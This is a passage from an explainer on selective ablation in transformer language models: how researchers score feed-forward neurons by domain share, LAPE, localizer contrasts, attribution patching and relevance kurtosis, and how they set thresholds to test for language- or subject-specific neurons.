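# Testing language models for domain-specific neurons by selective ablation

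## What the test asks and what it acts on

Selective ablation tests whether a neural network keeps one of its abilities in a particular set of its parts. A language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In outline, a researcher testing one picks a class of text, such as Chinese, and finds the neurons that are most active while the model processes it. The researcher then sets those neurons to zero and measures how well the model still predicts Chinese, English, Spanish and Python code. If only its predictions of Chinese get worse, there is some reason to think the model had a Chinese part. There is no such reason if its predictions get worse for every class of text or for none.

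Chinese is an example of a *domain*, which is any class of inputs or tasks that the experimenter chooses to compare with others. Researchers have run the test on languages, program code, image classes, academic subjects and kinds of reasoning, and the results depend heavily on which domains they compare.

### The feed-forward neuron

Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of near-identical layers. For every token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer updates these numbers by adding to them. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, followed by a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token in the residual stream. Each feed-forward block expands those 4,096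 numbers to 14,336 and then shrinks them back.

The test acts on neurons, which are the 14,336 intermediate units in each layer, or 458,752 across all 32 layers. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) give the same total for this model in *Decodable but Not Detachable*. They run the whole test on three models, and a larger model doesn't always have more neurons. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 250,880, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B has 229,376.

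A neuron computes one number per token. Mistral, Llama and Qwen models all use a gated design, SwiGLU, which *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) introduced and which *Prox* (2026) describes as still the most widely adopted of its family. In this design each neuron has two input weight vectors, g and u, and one output weight vector, v. Writing x for the normalised residual stream at some token, the neuron's activation is

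a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)).

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones close to zero, so the first factor works as a gate on the second. Suppose g · x is 2 and u · x is 3. The activation is then about 5.3. If g · x is −4 instead, the activation is about −0.2 and the neuron contributes next to nothing. The block's output (leaving out bias terms, which many models lack) is a sum over its neurons:

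a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₁₄₃₃₆v₁₄₃₃₆.

Each neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. The activation can be strongly negative, as in the example above with u · x = −3. The same neuron can therefore add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. This is a good reason to score neurons by the absolute size of their activations, since positive and negative values could cancel out in a plain average.

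Setting a neuron's activation to zero removes its term from the sum that forms the block's output. The other terms in that block don't change, but every later layer receives a different residual stream, so the damage to the final prediction can arise in layers well after the neuron's own.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) gives a reason to expect domain-specific neurons. It proposed that a neuron's input weights match some pattern in the text and that its output vector favours the tokens that tend to come next. A Chinese neuron could therefore match Chinese characters and favour more of them. It is less clear what pattern a biology neuron would match, since biology questions share most of their words with other questions in English.

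Papers count different things as neurons, so percentages of neurons from different papers may not be comparable. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, count over 1.1 billion in a model with 72 billion parameters, far more than the model's intermediate units alone. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, treat each column of a feed-forward block's weight matrices as a neuron.

### Decodable, selective, necessary

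People easily confuse three different claims: that the model's activations carry information about biology, that a particular neuron responds to biology, and that the model needs that neuron for biology.

A domain is *decodable* if a simple classifier can tell from the model's activations which domain an input came from. The classifier is usually a linear probe, which compares a weighted sum of activations with a threshold. A neuron is *selective* for a domain if it responds to, or contributes to, that domain much more than other domains. A set of neurons is *causally necessary* for a domain if ablating the set lowers performance on that domain.

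A probe can identify a text's subject from a model's neurons even if no single neuron specializes in that subject. If 10,000 neurons were each one percent more active on biology than on physics, none would count as a biology neuron, but summing their activity would average out much of the noise and could separate the two subjects well. Armstrong and colleagues found something like this in real models. A probe identified the academic subject with over 85% accuracy, although no neuron had more than 60% of its activity on a single subject.

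A model does not necessarily use the information that a probe can read from it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained very small transformers on strings of nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. A probe could recover the nesting depth from the residual stream. Removing the directions that the probe used did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task, but blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points. The models may still use depth, because further interventions suggested that the attention mechanism draws on those directions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap for a probe that separates true statements from false ones. The features that line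 up best with the probe's weights are not necessarily the features that drive the model's answers.

Selectivity without necessity is the case that matters most for domain neurons. Le and Li took neurons in Llama 2 7B that an earlier method had picked out as Vietnamese from their activation statistics, and set them to zero. Accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test went from 0.372 to 0.383. The test was capable of registering a loss, since a different set of neurons under the same budget brought the score down to 0.223. A selective neuron can be dispensable because other neurons carry the same information, or because its output vector hardly moves the prediction. (It does make its domain decodable, since its activation alone is a crude probe. So selectivity brings decodability with it, and the reverse fails.)

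It is easy to find neurons that a model needs for one domain but that are not selective for it. When Qin and colleagues zeroed five units in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts, rose from about 11 to about 1.5 million. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports that ablating five neurons is enough to break LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes images as well as text, and that the same five neurons do so for all ten categories of object tested. Someone who ablated such neurons and tested the model only on Chinese would mistake them for Chinese-specific neurons. For this reason, Armstrong and colleagues exclude the 0.1% of neurons with the highest average activity from their selected sets.

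A component can affect a model's output even when a probe finds little information in it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in vision transformers that count objects. Some middle-layer activations held little decodable information about the count, but replacing them with their values from another image changed the model's answer.

### What "module" can mean

Under the strictest functional definition, a module is a set of neurons that respond mainly to one domain and that the model needs for that domain and little else. Armstrong and colleagues call such a set a parametric shell.

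A looser sense requires only a *separable function*, meaning that removing some set of units takes away one ability and leaves the others more or less intact. The units may be active on many kinds of input. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) have this sense in mind in *Dissecting Language Models* when they give their aim as "separability rather than sparsity". Any set of units that meets the stricter sense also meets this one, but a function could be separable even if its neurons don't look selective at all.

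Both senses are matters of degree. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) follows neuroscience in using "functional specialisation" for cases where a function consistently recruits only part of a system, and "modularity" for cases where the specialisation is very pronounced. Whoever uses the word "modularity" decides how pronounced the specialisation has to be.

*A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) defines a *structural* module by its wiring, with dense connections among its own nodes and sparse connections to the nodes of other modules. There is evidence that wiring often doesn't reveal function. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) built networks from two halves of 100 neurons each. Each half received one handwritten digit, and the network had to output one digit or the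 other depending on whether the two were both odd or both even. The halves needed to exchange only a single bit to solve this, so each could in principle have specialised in its own digit.

Béna and Goodman varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the halves that actually existed, and measured structural modularity as

Q = ½ × (1 − p) / (1 + p),

which runs from 0 for full connection to 0.5 for complete separation. At Q = 0.35, which corresponds to about 18% of the possible cross-connections, the halves showed little or no specialisation on any of the three measures used. On two of the measures specialisation began to rise only above Q = 0.49, that is, with fewer than 1% of the cross-connections in place. These were tiny recurrent networks on a made-up task, so the exact numbers won't carry over to language models. The warning against inferring function from wiring probably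 does.

Ablation can test for selective and necessary neurons and for separable function, but it gives no evidence about structural modules. Such modules are hard even to look for in a feed-forward block, because its neurons have no direct connections to one another and all share the same residual stream.

### The five steps

The researcher first chooses texts for each domain; for languages and code, Armstrong and colleagues used 96 segments of 512 tokens per domain. The researcher then runs the model on those texts, records every neuron's activation and calculates how strongly each neuron favours each domain. A threshold determines which neurons count as belonging to a domain. In Mistral-7B, for instance, taking the top 2% for Chinese selects 9,175 neurons. The researcher ablates that set while the model runs and, in a separate run, ablates 9,175 randomly drawn neurons to measure the harm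 from losing that many neurons of any sort. The losses are recorded in a damage matrix, a table with one row for each ablated set and one column for each domain tested. If the model has cleanly separate parts, the large numbers lie on the diagonal, where each domain is tested with its own set ablated, and the other cells stay near zero.

### History

The reasoning is older than neural networks. In 1861 the French physician Paul Broca described a patient who had lost nearly all speech but still understood much of what people told him, and whose left frontal lobe was found to be damaged. Neuropsychologists reasoned from many such cases that if damage in one place removes one ability and spares others, that place matters specifically for that ability. The evidence is stronger when two patients have opposite losses, a pattern called a double dissociation. But injuries rarely match the borders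 of a brain region, and experimenters can't choose their location. In an artificial network, a researcher can silence any unit and then restore it. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) adds that researchers can measure both the selectivity and the importance of the same unit.

When researchers did this with image classifiers, the two measurements disagreed. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) adapted a selectivity index from neuroscience that is 0 for a unit equally active on all classes of image and 1 for a unit active on only one. The index was a poor guide to how much overall accuracy fell when the unit was removed. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) replied that overall accuracy was the wrong measure, because removing one selective unit could badly hurt accuracy on its own class. With a hundred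 equally common classes, even losing one of them completely lowers overall accuracy by at most one percentage point. This is the reason to give every domain its own column in the damage matrix. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) raised the problem of redundancy. Removing one unit may have no effect because others do the same work, which is a reason to remove whole sets.

Selective pruning of language models followed in 2023 and 2024. Pochinkov and Schoots tried to remove the ability to write code while keeping general text prediction, and the reverse. They divided each neuron's average absolute activation on the text to forget by its average on the text to retain. They then deleted the 2% of feed-forward neurons with the highest ratios, recalculated the ratios and repeated the process. They recalculated because a backup part of a model sometimes takes over from one that has been removed.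 Also in 2024, Tang and colleagues published LAPE, which identifies language neurons by how often they are active in each language. Le and Li later found that the Vietnamese neurons identified by LAPE were dispensable.

### Why the answer matters

The test helps us understand models by checking whether human categories correspond to anything separate inside the network. Biology is a natural category for a university, but a model may have no separate machinery for it, or none that this way of picking neurons can find.

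Whether a model has domain-specific neurons matters in practice for unlearning, the removal of an ability from a trained model. Pochinkov and Schoots chose coding as a low-risk stand-in for skills that people might want to remove, such as manipulation. They argue that training on human feedback can suppress a behaviour without removing the knowledge behind it, since adversarial prompts have brought suppressed behaviours back. Deleting the neurons responsible might be more thorough, provided that such neurons exist and do little else. If the model's other abilities depend on the same neurons, deleting them damages those abilities too.

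Editing, where an engineer changes one ability of a finished model and leaves the others alone, depends on the same thing. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that neuron-level editing is feasible for languages, but they find no comparable structure for academic subjects. The reverse would be more useful for safety, since dangerous knowledge usually belongs to a subject, such as an area of chemistry or biology, and few people want to remove a language from a model. However, they tested only four very broad subject categories, so a narrower topic might behave differently.

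## Choosing texts and scoring neurons

A neuron may respond strongly to biology questions because they share a layout, a typical length or a source, rather than because they are about biology. No scoring formula can distinguish these causes afterwards, so the researcher has to choose texts that separate them.

### Choosing the texts

In a pilot experiment, Armstrong and colleagues gave their models complete multiple-choice questions, including the answer options. They found that activations at the last token grouped more by the letter the model was about to predict than by the subject of the question. This is expected, because the model has to choose between A, B, C and D at the last token. If C were the most common answer in a sample of biology questions, a neuron that promotes the letter C would be mistaken for a biology neuron. The researchers therefore removed the answer options and the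 word "Answer:", and averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens of the question.

They scored neurons while the model read questions without answer options, but measured damage on multiple-choice answers. This solution would therefore miss any neuron that becomes active only when the model has options to compare.

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a more extreme case in Qwen3-14B. Probes on the model's activations perfectly separated tasks that call for deduction, induction and abduction (inferring the likeliest explanation). But the tasks also differed in format, and format alone was enough for perfect separation. The paper recommends giving all the tasks the same layout, the same number of options and a similar vocabulary. As a statistical check, it also recommends subtracting from the activations whatever the format predicts and testing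 whether a probe can still separate the tasks.

The source of a text can affect the score in the same way. Armstrong and colleagues took three of their four subject categories from one exam collection, MMLU, and the fourth, elementary science, from two other question sets. A neuron that responds to the phrasing of those two sets would look like an elementary science neuron. They found that no neuron had over 60% of its activity on one subject, and this flaw doesn't weaken that finding because it could only have helped them find such neurons. But the probe may owe some of its accuracy to recognising the source, which weakens the contrast between the probe and the neurons.

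Their language texts have a similar flaw, but this one biases the test in favour of the result. The English came from Wikipedia articles, the code from a set of programming exercises, and the Spanish and Chinese from OPUS-100, a collection of translated sentences. Some "English" neurons could therefore be neurons for encyclopaedic prose. The Spanish and Chinese neurons are less likely to have this problem, because a neuron that responds to the style of OPUS-100 would split its activity between the two languages and couldn't get a high share for either. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) avoided most of this problem by using Wikipedia for all seven of its languages. Wikipedias in different languages also differ in topic, so translations of the same sentences would match even more closely.

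Whether to match vocabulary across domains depends on the claim being tested. Chinese characters are part of what makes a text Chinese, so it makes sense to keep them in the comparison. The choice is less clear for academic subjects. A neuron that responds to the word "enzyme" is in some sense a biology neuron, but finding one is little evidence that the model has separate mechanisms for answering biology questions. The same difficulty arises with kinds of reasoning, because problems about physical objects use different words from problems about people.

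A *minimal pair* is two versions of a text that differ in a single detail that changes the correct continuation. The two versions match in vocabulary, length and format. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used pairs such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", or a sentence about "the key" and the same sentence about "the keys". They discarded pairs whose versions had different numbers of tokens. They also discarded pairs where the model got either version wrong, because a difference in activations could then come from that failure.

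Length also matters for texts that don't come in pairs. The first and last tokens carry a fifth of the weight in an average over a ten-token question, but only about 0.4% in an average over a 512-token passage. Armstrong and colleagues cut all their language texts to 512 tokens for this comparison, though their subject questions varied in length.

The researcher should also test on different items from the ones used to pick the neurons. Among 458,752 neurons, some will score high because of a name or phrase that recurs in the sample. Removing them will hurt prediction on that sample more than on the domain in general. Tang and colleagues tested on a separate million tokens per language, all written after September 2022 so that the models couldn't have trained on them. Han and colleagues went further and tested each set of neurons on different tasks, so neurons picked using addition problems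 might be tested on a logic problem. Armstrong and colleagues describe a single pool of 96 passages per language and mention no separate pool for testing. This is probably only a small weakness for languages, because the main thing two Chinese passages share is the language itself.

Scoring neurons that fire rarely takes more text. Tang and colleagues used 100 million tokens per language. The 96 passages come to about 49,000 tokens per domain, in which a neuron that fires on one token in 10,000 would fire about five times, too few to say much about it.

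### Scores that measure response

**Domain share.** The simplest approach is to ask how a neuron's activity divides among the domains. For each domain d, let M_d be the neuron's mean absolute activation over all the tokens of all the texts. With K domains, the share is

σ_d = M_d / (M_1 + M_2 + … + M_K).

A neuron that is equally active on four domains has a share of 0.25 for each, and one that is active only on Chinese has a share of 1 for Chinese. Armstrong and colleagues add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. With only two domains, the share ranks neurons in the same order as the ratio that Pochinkov and Schoots used to find coding neurons.

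The share doesn't reflect how large the activations are. A neuron with a mean of 0.001 on Chinese and 0.0001 on each of three other domains has a Chinese share of 0.77, although it barely activates on any of them. The share also depends on which domains the experimenter includes. A neuron with a mean of 1.0 on Spanish and 0.1 on each of English, Chinese and code has a Spanish share of 0.77. If the experimenter adds Portuguese, and the neuron's mean there is 0.9, the Spanish share falls to 0.45 even though the neuron hasn't changed.

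*Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) uses the same absolute activations but scores neurons by a difference instead of a share. It subtracts a neuron's mean on a set of distractor prompts from its mean on the target prompts, then divides the result by the neuron's standard deviation. This picks out neurons that respond reliably more to the target, even if only slightly. A neuron with a target mean of 1.05, a distractor mean of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.01 gets a very high score of 5, although its share is only 0.51.

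**Firing probability.** Tang and colleagues count how often a neuron is active and ignore how strongly. They call a neuron active on a token if the output of its gate, SiLU(g · x), is above zero. For each language k this gives a probability p_k. They divide each p_k by the sum over all languages, so that the results p′_k add up to 1, and then compute the entropy:

LAPE = −(p′_1 log p′_1 + p′_2 log p′_2 + … + p′_K log p′_K).

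LAPE stands for language activation probability entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a total is spread. LAPE is zero if a neuron is active in only one language, and reaches its maximum, log K, if the neuron is active equally often in all K languages. A low LAPE therefore indicates a language-specific neuron.

Dividing by the sum removes information about how often the neuron fires overall, so a neuron that fired only once, in Vietnamese, would have an entropy of zero. To exclude such cases, Tang and colleagues also require a neuron to fire often in at least one language. In the largest model they tested, with 70 billion parameters, it had to fire on more than 51.5% of that language's tokens, which rules out any neuron that responds only to a single Chinese word or grammatical form.

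A neuron's entropy doesn't show which language it belongs to, and two languages can share a neuron with a low score. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), which applies LAPE to emotions in speech, therefore uses the firing probabilities to assign each neuron to an emotion. It also tries a simpler alternative, the neuron's firing probability for one emotion minus its average over all emotions. The size of this difference can be large for a neuron that fires unusually rarely for anger, as well as for one that fires unusually often.

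A more serious problem with LAPE is that it ignores how strongly a neuron fires. Suppose a neuron's gate is positive on every token, with an output near 0.5 for English and near 2 for Chinese. It fires with probability 1 in both languages, so its entropy is at the maximum, even though its output alone is enough to tell them apart. The domain share would probably detect this neuron. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) proposes comparing the full distributions of a neuron's gate outputs for each pair of languages. The overlap between two distributions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no values in common. A neuron counts as English if its distribution for English barely overlaps with its distribution for any other language, whether its outputs for English are high or low. Between 63% and 72% of the English neurons identified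 this way had a negative average gate output on English text, so a count of positive values would miss them.

The same paper points out that LAPE only works on gate outputs. The full activation is the gate output times u · x, which can have either sign. If u · x is positive half the time regardless of what the gate does, the full activation is also positive half the time in every language. The entropy is then close to its maximum for all neurons and can't separate them. Consistent with this, gates in two models were positive on about 25% of tokens and full activations on about 50%. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating neurons that LAPE picked from gate outputs damaged the target language 22.8 times as much as the others. For neurons picked from full activations, the ratio was 4.5. But scoring only the gate ignores u · x. If u · x is near zero whenever the gate is open, LAPE can give an excellent score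 to a neuron that adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

Tang and colleagues also tried replacing the firing probability with the mean activation, which is close to the domain share. This worked worse, because ablating the neurons selected this way for Indonesian also harmed Spanish. Armstrong and colleagues got cleaner results from mean activations, but they also used absolute values and full activations, worked with different models, and left out the most active neurons. It isn't clear which of these differences mattered.

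**The localizer contrast.** Neuroscientists use short experiments called localizers to find the part of a person's brain that handles a given function. For language, the person reads sentences and then strings of made-up words, and the researchers look for places that respond more to the sentences. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave the same material to language models: 240 sentences of twelve words each, and 240 strings of twelve non-words. For each unit they took its activation at the final token and computed Welch's t, a standard statistic for the difference between two averages:

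t = (m_s − m_n) / √(v_s/240 + v_n/240),

where m_s and m_n are the unit's mean activations on sentences and non-words, and v_s and v_n are the variances. The units with the largest positive t make up the model's "language network".

Their units are the numbers in the residual stream after each layer, not neurons in the sense used here. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token has 131,072 such units. Many neurons add to each number, so silencing one unit disrupts the contributions of all those neurons. The formula would work just as well on neurons.

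A contrast can pick out units that respond to any difference between its two conditions. Sentences have familiar words, grammar and meaning, which strings of non-words lack, and a high t doesn't show which of these a unit responds to. It also doesn't show that the unit responds most to sentences, since it might respond even more to computer code. AlKhamissi and colleagues checked both points with scrambled sentences (words without grammar), sentences with invented content words (grammar without familiar words), arithmetic and C++ code. The units they had picked responded most to ordinary sentences.

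The quality of a localizer also depends on how many texts it compares. Their localizer for reasoning about other people's beliefs compares ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs or maps. With ten stories on each side, roughly one unit in a hundred would reach a t of 2.55 by chance, even if no unit responded to beliefs. They then ablated the top 1% of units. Some of those units may well have been selected by chance, which could partly explain why this localizer worked in some models and failed in others.

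### Scores that estimate contribution

Domain share, LAPE and the localizer all measure what a neuron does when the model reads certain texts, but not what happens to the neuron's output afterwards. Attribution patching and CRANE's relevance scores estimate how much the neuron adds to the model's answer.

**Attribution patching.** Take the pair "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table". After the original the model should continue with "are", and after the alternative with "is". Let L be the model's preference for the right continuation of the original, measured as the raw score (logit) it gives to "are" minus the one it gives to "is". One could test a neuron by running the model on one sentence, giving the neuron the value it had on the other sentence, and seeing how far L moves. But that takes a separate run for every neuron. Attribution patching estimates all the results at once:

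score = (z_original − z_alternative) × ∂L/∂z.

Here z is the neuron's activation, and the gradient ∂L/∂z is the rate at which L changes for small changes in z. If a neuron's activation is 3 on the original sentence and 1 on the alternative, and L rises by 0.4 per unit of activation, the estimated effect is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. One run on each sentence, plus one backward pass to compute the gradients, gives this estimate for every neuron in the model.

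Han and colleagues calculate the score at the last token before the answer and add it up over all the pairs in a task. A neuron scores high only if both the difference in activation and the gradient are large. Many neurons respond differently to "key" and "keys" without affecting the choice of verb, and these score low because their gradients are small. Reversing a pair, so that the singular sentence is the original, changes the sign of both factors and leaves their product the same. Han and colleagues keep only neurons with a positive total, which push the model towards the right answer.

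This score depends on an approximation, because a gradient describes the effect of small changes and swapping a neuron's value may be a large one. When several neurons do the same job, changing any one of them may barely affect the model, so all of them may score low. Han and colleagues also look only at the last token, so they don't count a neuron that responds to the plural when the model processes "keys", three words earlier.

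The most important limitation comes from the minimal pairs. If a neuron has the same activation on both versions, the first factor is zero and so is the score, no matter how much the model depends on the neuron. Suppose a neuron is active on every addition problem and causes later layers to add. It would be equally active on "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", so attribution patching would give it a score of zero. Similarly, a neuron with a steady activation on all Chinese text would get a score of zero from pairs of Chinese sentences, although its domain share could be close to 1. Minimal pairs remove most of the effect of format because both versions have the same format, but they also remove the effect of everything else the versions share.

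Attribution patching on minimal pairs therefore mainly finds neurons carrying the detail that determines the answer, while domain share mainly finds neurons that are active throughout a domain. Two papers using different scores could reach different conclusions about whether a model has separate parts, and both could be right.

Dropping the alternative from the formula can preserve what the two versions share. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) selects Chinese and English units by multiplying the gradient by the activation. This is the formula above with z_alternative set to zero, so it estimates the effect of switching the neuron off. A neuron that is steadily active on Chinese can then score high, but so can one that responds to the format of the texts, so the matching problem returns.

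A score based on minimal pairs can still measure a neuron's response rather than its causal effect. *Neuron-Level Linguistic Selectivity in LLMs via Minimal Pairs* scores a neuron by how reliably its last-token activation separates the acceptable sentence of each pair from the unacceptable one. The formula has no gradient, so it measures response, as the localizer contrast does.

**CRANE's relevance scores.** Le and Li start from the output and work backwards, using an older technique called layer-wise relevance propagation. It begins with a number at the model's output and divides that number among the units that fed into it, according to how much each one supplied. It then divides each unit's part among the units below, and so on down to the first layer. The total stays the same at every step:

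sum of relevance in layer l = sum of relevance in layer l − 1.

A neuron's relevance for a text is its contribution to the total, summed over tokens. There is no alternative version of the text to compare against, so nothing cancels out.

Le and Li don't rank neurons by average relevance. They collect each neuron's relevance R over many texts in one language and compute the kurtosis of those values,

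kurtosis = E[(R − μ)⁴] / s⁴,

where E stands for the average over texts, μ is the mean of R and s is its standard deviation. Kurtosis is high when most values lie close together and a few lie very far out. They adjust the values within each layer, and look for neurons whose kurtosis is high in the target language and low in the others. Their reasoning is that a neuron a language really needs tends to have its relevance concentrated in this way.

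Kurtosis is an odd thing to measure here. A neuron with a relevance of 1 on one Chinese text in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of about 98. If its relevance is 1 on half of the texts, its kurtosis drops to 1, the lowest possible value, although it now contributes to fifty times as many texts. Kurtosis also doesn't measure the size of the contribution, since multiplying all the values by a thousand leaves it unchanged. A neuron that matters a great deal to every Chinese sentence could easily score too low to be selected.

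Le and Li describe the ranking as a way to find candidate neurons and rely on ablation to show which ones matter. They list the use of kurtosis as a limitation of their method, since it is only one of several statistics they could have used. Removing the neurons it selected did damage Llama 2's Vietnamese reading, but it is hard to tell whether the selection worked because of kurtosis or because of the underlying relevance values.

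### One example, three rankings

Three invented neurons show how much the scores for a single neuron can differ. Suppose the domains are Chinese, English, Spanish and code, and attribution patching uses 100 minimal pairs of Chinese sentences. The two sentences in each pair differ by one word, which changes what should come next.

Neuron A is almost always active in every domain, with a mean absolute activation of 2.0. Its activation varies slightly with context, and later layers use this variation. On each Chinese pair, its activations are 2.2 and 1.8, and the gradient is 0.5.

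Neuron B responds to one uncommon Chinese expression. It fires on 1% of Chinese tokens, with an activation of about 3, and never fires elsewhere. The expression occurs in one version of a single pair. The neuron's activation is 3 in that version and 0 in the other, and the gradient is again 0.5.

Neuron C fires on 80% of Chinese tokens and 10% of tokens in every other domain, but nothing downstream uses its output, so its gradient is zero.

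| | A: always active | B: rare but exclusive | C: active but unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing probability, Chinese | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Firing probability, each other domain | 0.95 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Mean absolute activation, Chinese | 2.0 | 0.030 | 1.6 |
| Mean absolute activation, each other domain | 2.0 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| Domain share for Chinese | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| LAPE (low means specific, maximum 1.39) | 1.39 | 0, but fires too rarely to qualify | 0.89 |
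| Attribution score, summed over 100 pairs | 20 | 1.5 | 0 |

Ranking by domain share gives the order B, C, A. LAPE ranks C first because B, despite having the best possible entropy, doesn't fire often enough to qualify, and A has the worst possible entropy. Attribution patching gives the order A, B, C, which puts LAPE's top neuron last.

Only B is both specific to Chinese and useful for it, and it affects just one token in a hundred. A ranks first in attribution patching because that score measures contribution to one task only. A would probably score just as high on English pairs. To find out whether a neuron is *specific*, the researcher has to repeat the procedure for other domains and check whether the same neurons score highly again, as Han and colleagues did with 46 tasks.

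Real scores also select different neurons, even when both measure response. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* compared its own single-language neurons in Llama-3.1-8B with those from LAPE. LAPE selected 4,587 neurons and the new method selected 2,972, but only 989 were in both sets. Ablating those 989 also had the most selective effect, so agreement between two scores may itself be a useful sign of selectivity.

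Missing a neuron that matters harms the test more than selecting one that doesn't. If a response score selects a neuron like C, removing it changes nothing, so C only takes up a place in the selected set, although enough such neurons could make a real module look unimportant. Ablation can't correct the opposite error, because the researcher never removes a neuron that the score missed. For example, a neuron might be equally active on biology and history but affect the answer only in biology, and no domain share would reveal this. Armstrong and colleagues accept that their method may miss such neurons, and suggest that scores based on gradients or relevance might find them. Their result for academic subjects is therefore stronger evidence against neurons that are mostly *active* on one subject than against neurons that are mostly *needed* for one.

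## Setting the threshold

After scoring every neuron for each domain, the researcher has to decide how high a score a neuron needs to be selected. Often the scores have no natural cutoff. When Armstrong and colleagues plotted each neuron's highest share across academic subjects, the distribution had a single peak and a quickly thinning tail, with no separate cluster of subject neurons.

### Fixed and rank thresholds

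A *fixed threshold* admits every neuron whose score passes a set value, such as a domain share above 0.60. A *rank threshold* admits a set proportion of neurons, such as the 2% with the highest shares, however high or low those shares are. Armstrong and colleagues use both. They count the neurons with a share above 0.60 to find out whether strongly selective neurons exist, and they ablate the top 2% for each domain to find out whether the model needs them. (They rank neurons by the share minus 1/K, where K is the number of domains. This gives the same order as the share itself.)

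A fixed threshold and a rank threshold can give very different impressions of the same model. No neuron passed 0.60 for academic subjects, so a fixed threshold at that value would have selected none to ablate. The rank threshold still selected 9,175 "biomedical" neurons in Mistral-7B, the same number as for Chinese.

The published figures show that those neurons had weak preferences. In every model, at least 99% of neurons had a highest subject share of 0.388 or less. The four subject sets hardly overlapped, so together they covered nearly 8% of the neurons. At least seven in eight of the selected neurons therefore had a share no higher than 0.388, so they were less than twice as active on their own subject as on the average of the other three. Ablating such a set tests whether the model depends on neurons with a mild preference for biology.

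Similarly, about 3,850 neurons in Mistral-7B had a share above 0.60 for one of the four language and code domains, but the four ablated sets contained 36,700 neurons in total. At least 89% of the ablated neurons therefore fell short of the threshold. The damage from ablating these sets can't be attributed to the neurons above 0.60 without ablating those neurons separately.

A rank threshold selects a full set of neurons even from an untrained model. *Modularity in Transformers* (2024) selected the top 1% of neurons for several classes of text in Mistral-7B, and did the same in a copy of the model with random weights. The neurons selected in the two versions overlapped to a degree that the paper calls surprising. A model with random weights still responds differently to different tokens, so some neurons will happen to be more active on code than on prose. Running the selection on an untrained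 copy takes little compute and shows how much selectivity comes from the texts alone.

Rank thresholds also differ in whether they rank all neurons together or rank them separately for each domain. LAPE gives each neuron a single entropy, so researchers can take the lowest 1% of all neurons and then assign those to languages. In Llama-3.1-8B this gave 1,057 Indonesian neurons but only 61 English ones, according to *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*. Taking the top 2% for each language would have given both the same number. The pooled ranking shows that English has few such neurons, but it makes the damage from ablation harder to compare, since removing 61 neurons may do less harm than removing 1,057 just because there are fewer of them. Ranking each language separately equalises the set sizes but may fill up the English set with barely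 selective neurons.

The ranking can also cover the whole model or one layer at a time. *SelectInfer* (Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues, 2026) takes the same percentage of neurons from every layer. Armstrong and colleagues rank neurons across the whole model, so their Spanish and Chinese sets can concentrate in the last layers. A per-layer threshold would have hidden that pattern and replaced some of those neurons with less selective ones from earlier layers.

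Whatever is ranked, researchers have to judge how many neurons to include. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) criticises an earlier method that took the 1,000 highest-scoring and 1,000 lowest-scoring neurons for each language, because it left unclear how many to take from each end. Some researchers also require a minimum level of activity, for the same reason that Tang and colleagues required a minimum firing rate. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) takes the 1% to 5% of neurons with the lowest LAPE, after discarding those that don't reach the 95th percentile of activity in any language.

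### What a share of 0.60 requires

A share of 0.60 sounds like a moderate preference, but its meaning depends on how many domains the researcher compares. Write M for the neuron's mean absolute activation on its favoured domain and m for the average of its means on the other K − 1 domains. The share is then

σ = M / (M + (K − 1)m),

and solving for the ratio of M to m gives

M / m = σ(K − 1) / (1 − σ).

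At σ = 0.60, this equals 1.5 × (K − 1). A neuron with a share of 0.60 is 1.5 times as active on its own domain as on all the others combined, and that combined total grows as the researcher adds domains.

| Number of domains, K | Share of a neuron with no preference | Activity needed for a share of 0.60, relative to the average of the others | Share of a neuron that is 4.5 times as active on its domain |
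|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.5 times | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 4.5 times | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 9 times | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 10.5 times | 0.39 |

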